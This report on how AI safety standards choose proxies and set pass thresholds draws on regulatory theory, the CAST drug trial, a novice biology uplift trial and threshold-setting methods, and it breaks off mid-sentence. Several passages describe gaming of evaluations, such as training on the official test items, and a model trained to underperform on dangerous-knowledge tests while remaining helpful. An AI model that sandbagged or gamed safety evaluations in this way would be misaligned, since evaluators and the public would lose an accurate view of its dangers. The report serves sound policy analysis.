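# Measurable proxies and pass thresholds in AI safety standards: how to set them and when to revise them

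## What proxies and pass thresholds do in a safety standard

A safety standard is a rule that a government, a standards body or a company sets to keep a product or an activity from harming people. Most safety standards measure something that tends to accompany the harm and is easier to observe than the harm itself, and they attach a consequence to a particular value of it. For example, a toy is illegal if its lead content exceeds a set number of parts per million. The harm, or its source, is the *hazard*. The quantity measured in its place is the *proxy*, and the value at which the consequence begins is the *threshold*. Regulators of food, aircraft and chemicals have used proxies and thresholds for decades. In artificial intelligence (AI), governments and developers began using them only in the past few years, and the connection between their proxies and danger is much less settled.

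### Why standards rely on proxies

Some hazards are too rare to measure by counting failures. Civil aviation tolerates less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI developers' safety policies with international risk standards, equates this to one failure in roughly 114,155 years of operation by a single aircraft. A manufacturer that flew a thousand test aircraft continuously would need more than a century to log a billion hours, so certification has to rely on evidence other than a count of crashes.

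Harm from lead in toys is fairly common, but it builds up so slowly that a child has had the toy for years by the time a clinic can detect it. Other harms are too serious for anyone to cause on purpose. A reactor operator does not melt a core to study the effects, and an AI developer cannot let someone try to build a biological weapon to find out whether a model would help.

In all these cases the regulator has to predict outcomes, which raises problems that measuring them does not. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003) report in *Performance-Based Regulation* on a workshop where officials from a dozen US agencies compared experiences. Participants saw fewer difficulties where an instrument in a smokestack measures emissions continuously. For fires, tanker spills and meltdowns, the regulator usually has to rely on a simulation, which depends on assumptions about such things as how people react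 to a fire alarm. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms may choose and interpret their models in ways that suit them without anyone lying. The same worry applies to testing an AI model before release, because a laboratory score is used to predict what will happen when people outside the laboratory use the model.

### The parts of a standard

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. A working standard also needs a hazard that justifies the rule, a test procedure that measures the quantity, and a consequence that follows from the result. In the US limit on lead in children's products, for example, the hazard is lead poisoning, the proxy is the total lead content of any part a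 child can reach, and the threshold is 100 parts per million. The test procedure is a laboratory analysis, and the consequence is that nobody may lawfully sell a product over the limit.

Keeping the parts separate is useful because they raise different kinds of questions. How much lead, or how many failures, a society will accept is a value judgement that no test can settle. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) bases a proposal for certifying AI systems on this distinction. Under it, a public authority first sets the acceptable probability of failure, and engineers then determine whether a system meets it. Levy and Perl think current conformity assessments fail to separate these two steps.

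The test procedure is the part of a standard that people most easily overlook, and it alone can determine whether a system passes. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent after small changes to the wording or format of the prompt. Levy and Perl take this as proof that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) can certify unsafe systems. A more modest reading is that a threshold is meaningful only if the standard specifies which wordings to use or samples across many of them. Even then, consistent results are not enough for a regulator, because a procedure can return the same answer every time and still measure the wrong thing. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, separates reliability, which is agreement between repeated measurements,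 from *validity*, which is whether the measurement captures what it is supposed to.

### Four jobs for a threshold

A *scope threshold* determines which developers or models a rule covers. For instance, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations on real numbers). Exceeding this threshold does not mean that a developer has failed a test.

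A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Several companies have written such levels into their safety frameworks. In the versions that Ziosi and colleagues compared in 2025, OpenAI had a "high" and a "critical" level, and Meta linked its levels to decisions to stop development, withhold the model or release it.

A *pass threshold* is a level that a system must meet before anyone may approve, release or go on using it. It is probably what most people picture when they hear of a safety standard. AI has very few such thresholds. Levy and Perl find no major AI framework that states acceptable risk as a number. Under their scheme, a statistical test would put an upper bound on a system's failure rate within a stated range of operating conditions, and the system would pass if that bound were below the rate the authority had set.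 They work through an example with an automatic braking system. The test covers only accidental failures, not deliberate attacks.

A *reporting threshold* sets how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported to an authority. A state might require a chatbot's developer to report a conversation that led to a hospital admission, but not one that only upset the user. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, because some reporting systems in other fields collected so many reports that the important ones were overlooked.

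A good proxy for one of these purposes can be a bad one for another, often because of timing. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but test results require a finished model, and the number of users is unknown until after release. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a rule on handling training data therefore cannot depend on a user count, because training is over by the time the developer learns that the rule applies. Compute is convenient for a scope threshold because it can be estimated early, but it would make a poor pass threshold because it takes no account of how a model reaches the public or what people do with it. User numbers help show how widely a harm could spread, but they become available too late to prevent the first one.

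Mistakes also have different consequences in scope thresholds and pass thresholds. If a scope threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on documentation, so a legislature can accept a crude measure and a low threshold. The same crude measure in a pass threshold would produce *false fails*, which keep safe, useful products off the market, or *false passes*, which let through dangerous systems that hurt people.

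### Design, performance and management standards

Some standards don't measure outcomes. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. A design standard (they call it technology-based) prescribes equipment or steps to follow. A performance standard prescribes a result and leaves the method to the firm. A management standard requires the firm to plan, which includes identifying hazards, choosing controls, monitoring them and correcting what goes wrong. Rules often mix these types. For example, US railway regulators require passenger cars to have a structure that absorbs crash energy, and they set how much of the impact it must absorb in a crash test.

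Performance standards depend most on proxies, because they judge compliance only by comparing a measurement with a threshold. Coglianese and Lazer therefore recommend them where the regulator can cheaply measure either the social outcome or "well-correlated proxies" for it. The further the proxy is from the goal, the more the standard relies on the link between them. A rule that airlines must prevent crash injuries states the goal itself but gives an inspector little to check in advance. A rule that an aircraft needs enough engine power to climb quickly is easy to check, but it protects passengers only to the extent that climbing quickly prevents crashes. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns that performance standards can work badly, and even create new problems, where nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

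The part that a design standard prescribes is arguably a proxy too, though a less obvious one, because the regulator assumes that its presence means safety. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead describe called prescription a possible "fig leaf", because the level of safety it delivers may be unknown.

Under a management standard, the firm chooses its own proxies and thresholds. In the food-safety system HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), for example, a meat processor identifies each point in production where it can control contamination, sets a limit for that point and records whether it stays within that limit. A management standard may also need a scope threshold to determine which firms it covers. The US rules on chemical accidents cover only firms that use more than a specified amount of listed substances.

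Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI should mainly be governed by management standards because the systems are too varied, and change too fast, for a regulator to write one test for all of them. They make an exception for narrow uses, such as an AI-assisted brake, which can reasonably be given the same test as any other brake. A general-purpose model has no comparable single task. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes medical scan analysis, where performance can be measured, from most human activities, which lack agreed metrics.

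The EU's AI Act contains both approaches. Article 9 requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems, while Article 15 sets requirements on accuracy, consistency and robustness, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes as proxy metrics. For AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), the paper considers accuracy and consistency especially problematic and robustness arguably the best suited of the three. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that regulators stop relying on benchmark scores and instead sort applications into high-risk ones, where a human must intervene, and low-risk ones. This still seems to rely on a proxy, the field of application, and someone still has to draw the line between the two tiers.

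There is little evidence for preferring one type of standard over another. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with the alternatives and found none, and Coglianese still found little empirical work in 2017. Coglianese and Crum cite lower toxic emissions in states with pollution-planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after HACCP was introduced. Officials can measure both harms afterwards, so these results are limited evidence about how well standards would prevent rare AI catastrophes.

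### How proxies and thresholds fail

A proxy is *too narrow* when it misses part of the hazard, so some dangerous systems pass wherever the threshold is set. US meat inspectors traditionally judged carcasses by sight and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff". It detects microbes badly, and stricter inspectors would not have found many more. Coglianese and Lazer recount that the Department of Agriculture responded in 1996 by requiring HACCP plans. Coglianese and Crum similarly note that banning racial variables from an AI model does not end discrimination if the model can learn it from zip codes.

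A threshold is *too loose* when the proxy measures the right thing but the threshold lets dangerous systems pass. A threshold or proxy is *too strict* when it rejects or burdens systems that are safe enough. One proxy can be both too narrow and too strict, as a company's headcount is when used to measure danger. Bommasani and colleagues caution against using headcount to decide which AI developers a law covers, since it could miss small firms with powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and include huge companies from other industries that are only trying out AI.

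A proxy has *decayed* when its link to the hazard has changed since the regulator chose it. For example, fire protection that suited an office building may not suit it after it becomes a warehouse. A proxy is *gamed* when a regulated party improves the reading without reducing the hazard, for instance by training a model on the questions in the official test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. Decay can happen without anyone intending it, and a new threshold may fix it for a while. Raising the threshold probably won't stop gaming, because a developer who can game a test at 90 percent can probably game it at 95.

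| Failure | Sign | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Harm comes from systems that passed comfortably, by a route that the test does not cover | Add a second measure or replace the proxy |
| Too loose | Harm is concentrated among systems that only just passed | Tighten the threshold |
| Too strict | Systems that failed prove safe on closer examination | Relax the threshold, or replace a proxy that reacts to harmless features |
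| Decayed | The same reading goes with more harm, or less, than it did in older systems | Re-estimate the link, then reset the threshold or change the proxy |
| Gamed | Scores rise on the official test and stay flat on an unannounced variant | Renew the test items, keep them secret and have outsiders run the test |

A proxy that is too narrow is easy to confuse with a threshold that is too loose, because people first notice either one when a system that passed causes harm. Suppose that a regulator licenses medical chatbots, whose advice can injure patients if it gives a wrong dose or fails to recognise an emergency. The regulator tests only doses, with a pass threshold of 90 percent correct. Four chatbots apply, and all pass. A scores 99 percent on doses but misses 30 in every 100 emergencies. B scores 96 percent and C scores 94 percent; each misses one emergency in 100, and both are safe.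 D also misses one in 100, but it scores 91 percent on doses, and that error rate is high enough to injure people.

At 90 percent all four chatbots pass, and A and D are false passes. Raising the threshold to 93 percent removes D, which passed only because the threshold was too low, but A still passes. At 95 percent C fails even though it is safe, and at 97 percent B fails too, which leaves a licence only for A, the chatbot that misses nearly a third of emergencies. A threshold above 99 percent would stop A, but it would also exclude every other applicant. The regulator can solve the problem by returning the dose threshold to 93 percent and adding a second test with a limit of five missed emergencies in 100. A and D then fail, and B and C get their licences.

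## Choosing a measure that stands for safety

The regulator of medical chatbots could have spotted its mistake before any patient was harmed. If it had listed the ways a chatbot can injure people, it would have noticed that a test of doses covers only one of them. Anyone choosing a proxy should therefore identify how the system could cause harm before considering what is easy to measure.

### A procedure for choosing

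To choose a measure, a standards body can first write down each route to the harm as a chain of events that must all happen before the harm occurs. It can then list what someone could measure at each link and score every candidate on five properties: how close it is to the harm, whether a result is available before deployment, what it costs, whether outsiders can verify it, and how well it resists manipulation.

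A regulator who measures what a model knows has to assume that the model will share that knowledge and that somebody can use it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the rule. If a legislature wants to spare start-ups, headcount or revenue may be adequate measures, but if it wants to discourage misuse of a dangerous ability, test results for that ability are the natural choice.

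A measure can't be used if it isn't available when the decision is made, which rules out user numbers for any decision before release. The effort of measuring includes the time people spend arguing over the method, and a rule can stall if they never agree. Measures also differ in how easily outsiders can verify them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an AI policy in New York to warn that letting companies alone decide whether a rule covers them can lead to "widespread null compliance". Outsiders with access to a model can rerun an evaluation, but checking a compute figure may require monitoring the hardware, and the size of a training dataset may be impossible to check from outside. A measure resists manipulation better when gaming it would take a company more money or effort.

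It is better to rule out any candidate that fails completely on a property the rule depends on, and then give closeness the most weight when comparing the rest. Adding up the five scores would be a mistake, because a low cost could then make up for a measure arriving too late or being checkable only by the developer.

### Four candidates for one hazard

A language model could help a novice make a biological weapon through the following chain of events. The model acquires the relevant knowledge in training and answers dangerous questions despite its safeguards. The novice asks useful questions and notices when an answer is wrong, then obtains materials, succeeds at the laboratory work and releases the product. A real analysis would need more detail and more than one chain. For example, Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*,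 points out that an attacker might combine several models that each looked safe when evaluated alone.

Even the short chain separates four measures that regulators and developers could use:

| Candidate | What it covers | Ready before release? | Cost | Can outsiders verify it? | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | An input to the model, before the first link | Yes, even before training | Very low | Partly, through whoever runs the hardware | Medium |
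| Multiple-choice test | The model's knowledge | Yes | Low | Yes, with access to the model and questions | Low |
| Expert red-teaming | Knowledge, safeguards and some of the questioning | Yes | Medium | Partly, because results vary with the testers | Medium |
| Controlled laboratory trial | The novice's questioning and laboratory work | Rarely | High | Yes, if the researchers register the plan in advance | High |

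Training compute is the most convenient of the four measures but the least directly tied to the harm. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in how much virology they learned. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as a first filter for finding developers who may deserve a closer look, though its use as a legal threshold is disputed.

A multiple-choice test measures safety one step more directly. When it tests for a dangerous ability, the developer benefits from a low score, so the common worry about inflated benchmark scores is reversed. A model that has memorised the questions looks more dangerous than it is, which does the public little harm. The greater risk is that a developer trains a model to do badly on exam-style questions while it remains helpful in conversation.

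In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. Kasirzadeh argues that the result depends on the testers' skill and imagination, which may fall short of a real attacker's. Testers can't try every prompt, and people may use the released model in ways that no tester thought of. For this hazard, red-teaming can also overstate the danger, because an expert who gets a wrong answer will probably notice and ask a better question, while a novice may do neither.

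In a controlled laboratory trial, novices attempt a set of laboratory tasks, and a randomly chosen half can use a model. This is the only candidate measure that involves observing novices at work. It still measures the hazard only indirectly, because the researchers have to choose safer tasks that require similar skills.

These scores suggest using a written test for frequent screening, but they do not justify basing a pass threshold on it. That would require evidence that the test's results rise and fall with the danger.

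### Evidence of validity

Psychologists developed the formal study of validity because they often test for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Three kinds of evidence matter most for a safety standard: content coverage, agreement with other measures, and prediction of outcomes.

Content coverage is how well the test items represent every important part of what the test should measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a language model will handle large numbers, which are hard for models. A biology test would have a similar gap if it covered only facts and not what to do when an experiment goes wrong.

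*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses tests of mathematical reasoning to explain two ways of checking a measure against others. If several benchmarks all measure that ability, their scores should rise and fall together, which is *convergent validity*. The pattern of correlations should also distinguish the ability from others, which is *discriminant validity*. If a virology test ranks models in the same order as a programming test, it may be measuring general ability. If so, a threshold on it would catch every strong model, including those with no dangerous knowledge.

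Evidence that a measure predicts outcomes is the most useful kind and the hardest to get. A licensing authority can follow new drivers for years and compare their crashes with their test results. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so the nearest substitute is to check whether a score predicts something closer to the harm, such as novices' success in a laboratory.

Bean and colleagues investigated how often the makers of language-model benchmarks supply evidence of this sort. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them with a keyword search and a language model, and had experts make the final selection of 445 benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts then coded the benchmarks on 21 questions. Nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere:

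- About 78 percent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment often had this problem, with targets such as "harmlessness".
- Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.
- About 12 percent took their items only from datasets that happened to be available, and another 27 percent did so in part.
- About 53 percent gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31 percent compared it with a more realistic setting.
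- Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A benchmark threshold is harder to use when scores come without an uncertainty estimate. If the threshold is 90 and a model scores 91, a regulator without that estimate cannot tell whether the model would pass again on another sample of questions.

The percentages are rough because agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper averaged only 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that AI companies release without formal peer review, so it provides little direct evidence about the tests companies use for their own safety decisions.

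A test that is valid for one claim may be weak evidence for another. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring school mathematics, but want more justification before anyone treats it as a measure of logical reasoning. Similarly, a biology test could measure a model's knowledge well and still be a poor guide to what a novice can do with that knowledge.

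### The stricter demand in medicine

A medical trial that counts deaths may need many patients and many years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this measure a *surrogate endpoint*, and the death or disease it replaces is the true endpoint.

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) requires that a statistical test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. A strong correlation between the two endpoints is not enough, because the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the true endpoint.

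In symbols, let x be the treatment, S(t) the history of the surrogate up to time t, and λ the rate at which patients die at time t. Prentice requires that

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

This means that once a doctor knows how the surrogate has changed in a patient over time, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't change the estimated risk. The surrogate must also help predict the risk, so that λ(t; S(t)) ≠ λ(t). An ordinary correlation between the surrogate and the outcome shows that the surrogate helps predict risk, but not that the treatment adds no further information.

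Suppose two patients have had the same blood pressure for a year, one with the help of a drug and one without. If the drug also damages the heart, the treated patient is in more danger. Blood pressure then doesn't capture the drug's full effect on risk, and a trial that measured only blood pressure would show a benefit.

A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Prentice notes that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower it, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. How much people smoke might help to compare education programmes meant to prevent lung cancer, but it would be useless for comparing drugs that are supposed to prevent the cancer without changing smoking habits.

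The criterion is hard to apply. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for people who plan trials, describes it as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One obstacle is that checking it requires data on both the surrogate and the true endpoint, and researchers use surrogates because data on the true endpoint are scarce. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, candidate surrogates are usually acceptable at the level of individual patients but less often at the level of treatments. This means that patients with better readings tend to live longer, but a drug that improves the readings may not prolong life.

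In an AI standard, whatever a developer does to get a model through the test plays the role of the treatment. Biology scores might correlate closely with danger across unmodified models. If a developer then trains one model to answer biology questions badly, its score falls, but its danger falls correspondingly only if everything that made it dangerous depended on the skill the test measures. Comparing unmodified models cannot show whether that is true, however strong the correlation.

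### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested a surrogate that many doctors would have found convincing. Some heart attack survivors have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Preliminary report* (1989), which announced the trial's first results, describes these beats as a risk factor for sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide could suppress the beats. Nobody knew whether the drugs also saved lives, though it seemed reasonable to expect that they would.

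Recruitment began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, which planned to enrol 4,400 heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, explains that patients first took the drugs openly so that the researchers could find those who responded. The researchers then randomly assigned the responders to a drug or a placebo in a double-blind comparison. This design favoured the drugs, because a drug had already suppressed the extra beats of everyone in the comparison.

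The trial's safety board reviewed the interim data on 11 April 1989. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an editorial from that year, describes the board's surprise. The researchers stopped encainide and flecainide that month because too many patients taking them had died. After a mean follow-up of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991).

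| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 percent on the drugs, about 2.4 times the 3.5 percent on placebo. The drugs had improved the surrogate and worsened the outcome. In Prentice's terms, they must have affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats did not capture, though the researchers could not say how. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until August 1991, when the researchers stopped that part early as well because of excess deaths.

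Heart failure, repeat heart attacks, fainting and the need for a pacemaker were about equally common in both groups, so measuring them would not have revealed the danger. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) adds that the drug companies' earlier data on more than 3,000 patients contained no indication of so serious an effect. Researchers found it only when they compared deaths in a randomised trial.

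CAST does not show that the drugs are harmful for every patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, objects that doctors extended the result to heart conditions the trial had not studied. The objection is fair and consistent with Prentice's view that a surrogate has to be judged for particular treatments and purposes. A surrogate's failure in one group of patients is a reason to check it in others, but does not prove that it fails in all of them.

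### Written biology tests and laboratory work

AI safety has few trials that check a convenient measure against something closer to the harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, and describe it as the largest and longest of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only.

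Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used a model. The trial measured what the models could contribute without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without. They calculated afterwards that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

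Less direct results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of model users succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the model users succeeded about six days earlier. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a more than twofold improvement. The researchers turned to this analysis only after completion rates proved low, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered endpoint.

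The researchers chose the language models for their strong scores on written biology benchmarks, on some of which leading models outperform experts. If these scores measured how much the models help novices, novices using them should have had a large advantage in the laboratory. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected such an advantage, predicting in a companion survey success rates of 27 percent with models and 12 percent without.

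Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Participants may also have used the models badly, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show manual techniques.

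A high score on a written test is weak evidence that a model gives novices substantial practical help. In mid-2025, a pass threshold based on such scores would probably have failed models that did not give that help, at least for this hazard. A low score may be more informative, since a model that cannot answer basic questions is unlikely to teach a novice much. Written tests could therefore help clear weak models, even if they cannot show that a strong one is dangerous.

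The trial cannot show that today's models are safe. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. By October 2026, all the trial's models were more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even this trial was only a proxy for the hazard.

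Trials like this are too slow to run before every release, but they could help calibrate quicker tests. A regulator could occasionally commission a trial of a model, give the same model several written and practical tests, and see which scores correspond to real help for novices. A single trial gives only one point of comparison, so the regulator would need to repeat the process with models of different strengths.

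### Combining proxies

Each of the four candidates misses part of the chain, so it makes sense to use more than one. Kasirzadeh suggests combining red-teaming with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour, and with monitoring after release. Under the EU's AI Act, as Bommasani and colleagues describe it, the regulator may consider factors besides compute, such as energy use, capability evaluations and the number of users, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model that no numerical threshold covers.

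A standard that uses several proxies needs a rule for combining their results, and the choice of rule changes both how often dangerous models pass and how often safe models fail. In a hypothetical set of 100 dangerous models and 100 safe ones, each test passes 20 of the dangerous models and fails 10 of the safe ones, and the tests' errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that fail |
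|---|---|---|
| One test | 20 | 10 |
| Two tests; failing either means failing overall | 4 | 19 |
| Two tests; only failing both means failing overall | 36 | 1 |
| Three tests; failing at least two means failing overall | about 10 | about 3 |

If failing either test is enough to fail a model, a dangerous model passes both 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of the time. A safe model passes both 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of the time, so 19 percent of safe models fail. If a model must fail both tests to be failed, more dangerous models pass and fewer safe models fail. Where a false pass could lead to many deaths, a regulator will usually prefer the first rule and accept more false fails. Using the majority result of three tests reduces both errors compared with a single test, but it requires a third test.

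These gains depend on the tests making different mistakes. If all three miss the same 20 dangerous models, those 20 pass under every rule. Two written biology tests may agree closely because both measure knowledge, but neither measures whether a novice can do the laboratory work. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes good measures as sharing a signal about the ability while each has its own errors. In CAST, a doctor who tracked fainting and heart failure as well as the number of extra beats would have had three proxies and still no warning of the deaths. Proxies from different links of the chain are more likely to cover one another's gaps.

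Going by the majority of test results makes sense only when the tests measure the same danger. Otherwise, a medical chatbot that passes two tests of dosing and fails one test of recognizing emergencies would pass overall. A regulator can use the majority result among the dosing tests to judge dosing, but should fail any chatbot that fails on either danger.

To save money, a regulator may give every model a cheap test and give an expensive one only to the models that fail it. A model is then rejected only if it fails both tests, and with the tests above, that rule would let 36 dangerous models through. The cheap test therefore needs a stricter threshold. Suppose it flags 98 of the 100 dangerous models but also 60 of the 100 safe ones. After the expensive test, about 22 dangerous models pass and 6 safe ones fail. That is only slightly more false passes than if every model took the expensive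 test, and 40 of the safe models skip it.

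## Setting the pass threshold when data are incomplete

Unlike in the last example, a regulator writing a new standard rarely knows the error rates of its tests. It may have a measure it trusts and a few results, but no record of which systems later hurt people, and it still has to choose a threshold. It can work back from a level of risk that society will tolerate, require a system to do at least as well as a human or an existing product, ask experts what is good enough, or take what current systems achieve and add a safety margin.

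### Working back from a tolerable risk

Once an authority has decided how much harm is tolerable, engineers can try to calculate which test result would keep the harm below that level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from industries that do this. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, operators in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators call this "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

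Suppose an authority tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that an AI model leads to a deadly biological attack, and analysts expect ten groups a year to attempt one with the model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 10,000, and the developer has to find the test score that corresponds to that increase. If the analysts can only estimate that between one and 100 groups will try, the permitted increase could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

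This method makes the value judgement explicit and lets an authority hold different hazards to the same standard. However, the authority still has to choose a tolerable level, and Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries. These levels are fairly similar for the risk to one person, which many regulators cap at 1 in a million per year, but they differ widely for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British body accepts a yearly probability of 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss body rejects anything above 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Differences in what the figures cover may explain part of the gap.

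A threshold borrowed from another standard is equally strict only if it covers the same risks as the original. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. Anyone who had applied the original figure of 30 in a million to the whole launch would have accidentally made the rule three times as strict.

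### Matching a human or an existing product

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. US regulators clear many medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Comparing a new system with an existing one lets regulators set a threshold without putting a number on tolerable risk. The data for the comparison often exist already. For example, insurers know how often people crash.

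It is difficult to choose what to compare a system with. The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers, and crash statistics don't separate out careful, competent ones. A program with the same error rate as a doctor can also do more harm, because a doctor who misreads a scan harms one patient, while the program may repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. Comparing products with each other can let performance decline gradually. If each new product may be up to two percentage points worse than the last, the fifth successor can be ten points worse than the original without anyone breaking the rule.

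When the hazard is a dangerous ability, the equivalent question is how much a model adds to the risk people already face, which policy researchers call *marginal risk*. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They want it expressed in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also point out that nobody has settled what the baseline is. If it includes competitors' models, each company can justify a reckless release by pointing to the reckless releases it expects from the others.

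### Asking experts

Examination boards often use a method named after the psychologist William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Each judge imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates, for every question, the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects the candidate to get, and the pass mark is the average of these sums across judges. On a five-question test, a judge who estimates 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 arrives at 3.5. If a second judge arrives at 2.9, the pass mark is 3.2.

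The method needs no data on outcomes, and it leaves a record that others can question item by item. But it depends heavily on who the judges are and how well they can picture the borderline candidate. Pharmacists have met barely competent colleagues, so they could probably set a pass mark for a chatbot that recommends doses, but nobody has seen a model that is barely able to help a novice make a weapon. The specialists and forecasters who predicted the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial expected language models to more than double the success rate, and the trial found no such effect. Expert judgement may be the only information available for such a hazard, but a regulator should treat the resulting number as a guess.

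### Adding a margin to present practice

Toxicologists traditionally set a safe daily intake for a food additive by dividing the highest dose that did no visible harm to laboratory animals by 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. An AI regulator could likewise find the strongest model that millions of people have used without known harm, look up its score on a test of dangerous knowledge, and set the limit for new models slightly below that score.

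This is usually the quickest method, and it produces a threshold that some products can already meet. But it assumes that present practice is safe. A lack of known harm may reflect luck, good safeguards or a model having been on the market for only a few months. The margin also needs its own justification, as each factor of ten has in toxicology. For an AI test, one justification would be that users often get a model to do more than its testers did.

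Where people already do the task and their results are on record, comparing the AI system's results with theirs is probably the best starting point. For rare catastrophes, a regulator may have to derive the threshold from a tolerable level of risk using very rough estimates, then add a margin to allow for their uncertainty.

### Weighing false passes against false fails

Whichever method produces the number, the threshold will sometimes be wrong, and the two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. Let F be the cost of failing a safe system, P the cost of passing a dangerous one, and p the probability that a system is dangerous, given all the evidence. Passing the system costs p × P on average, and failing it costs (1 − p) × F. Passing is the cheaper choice when

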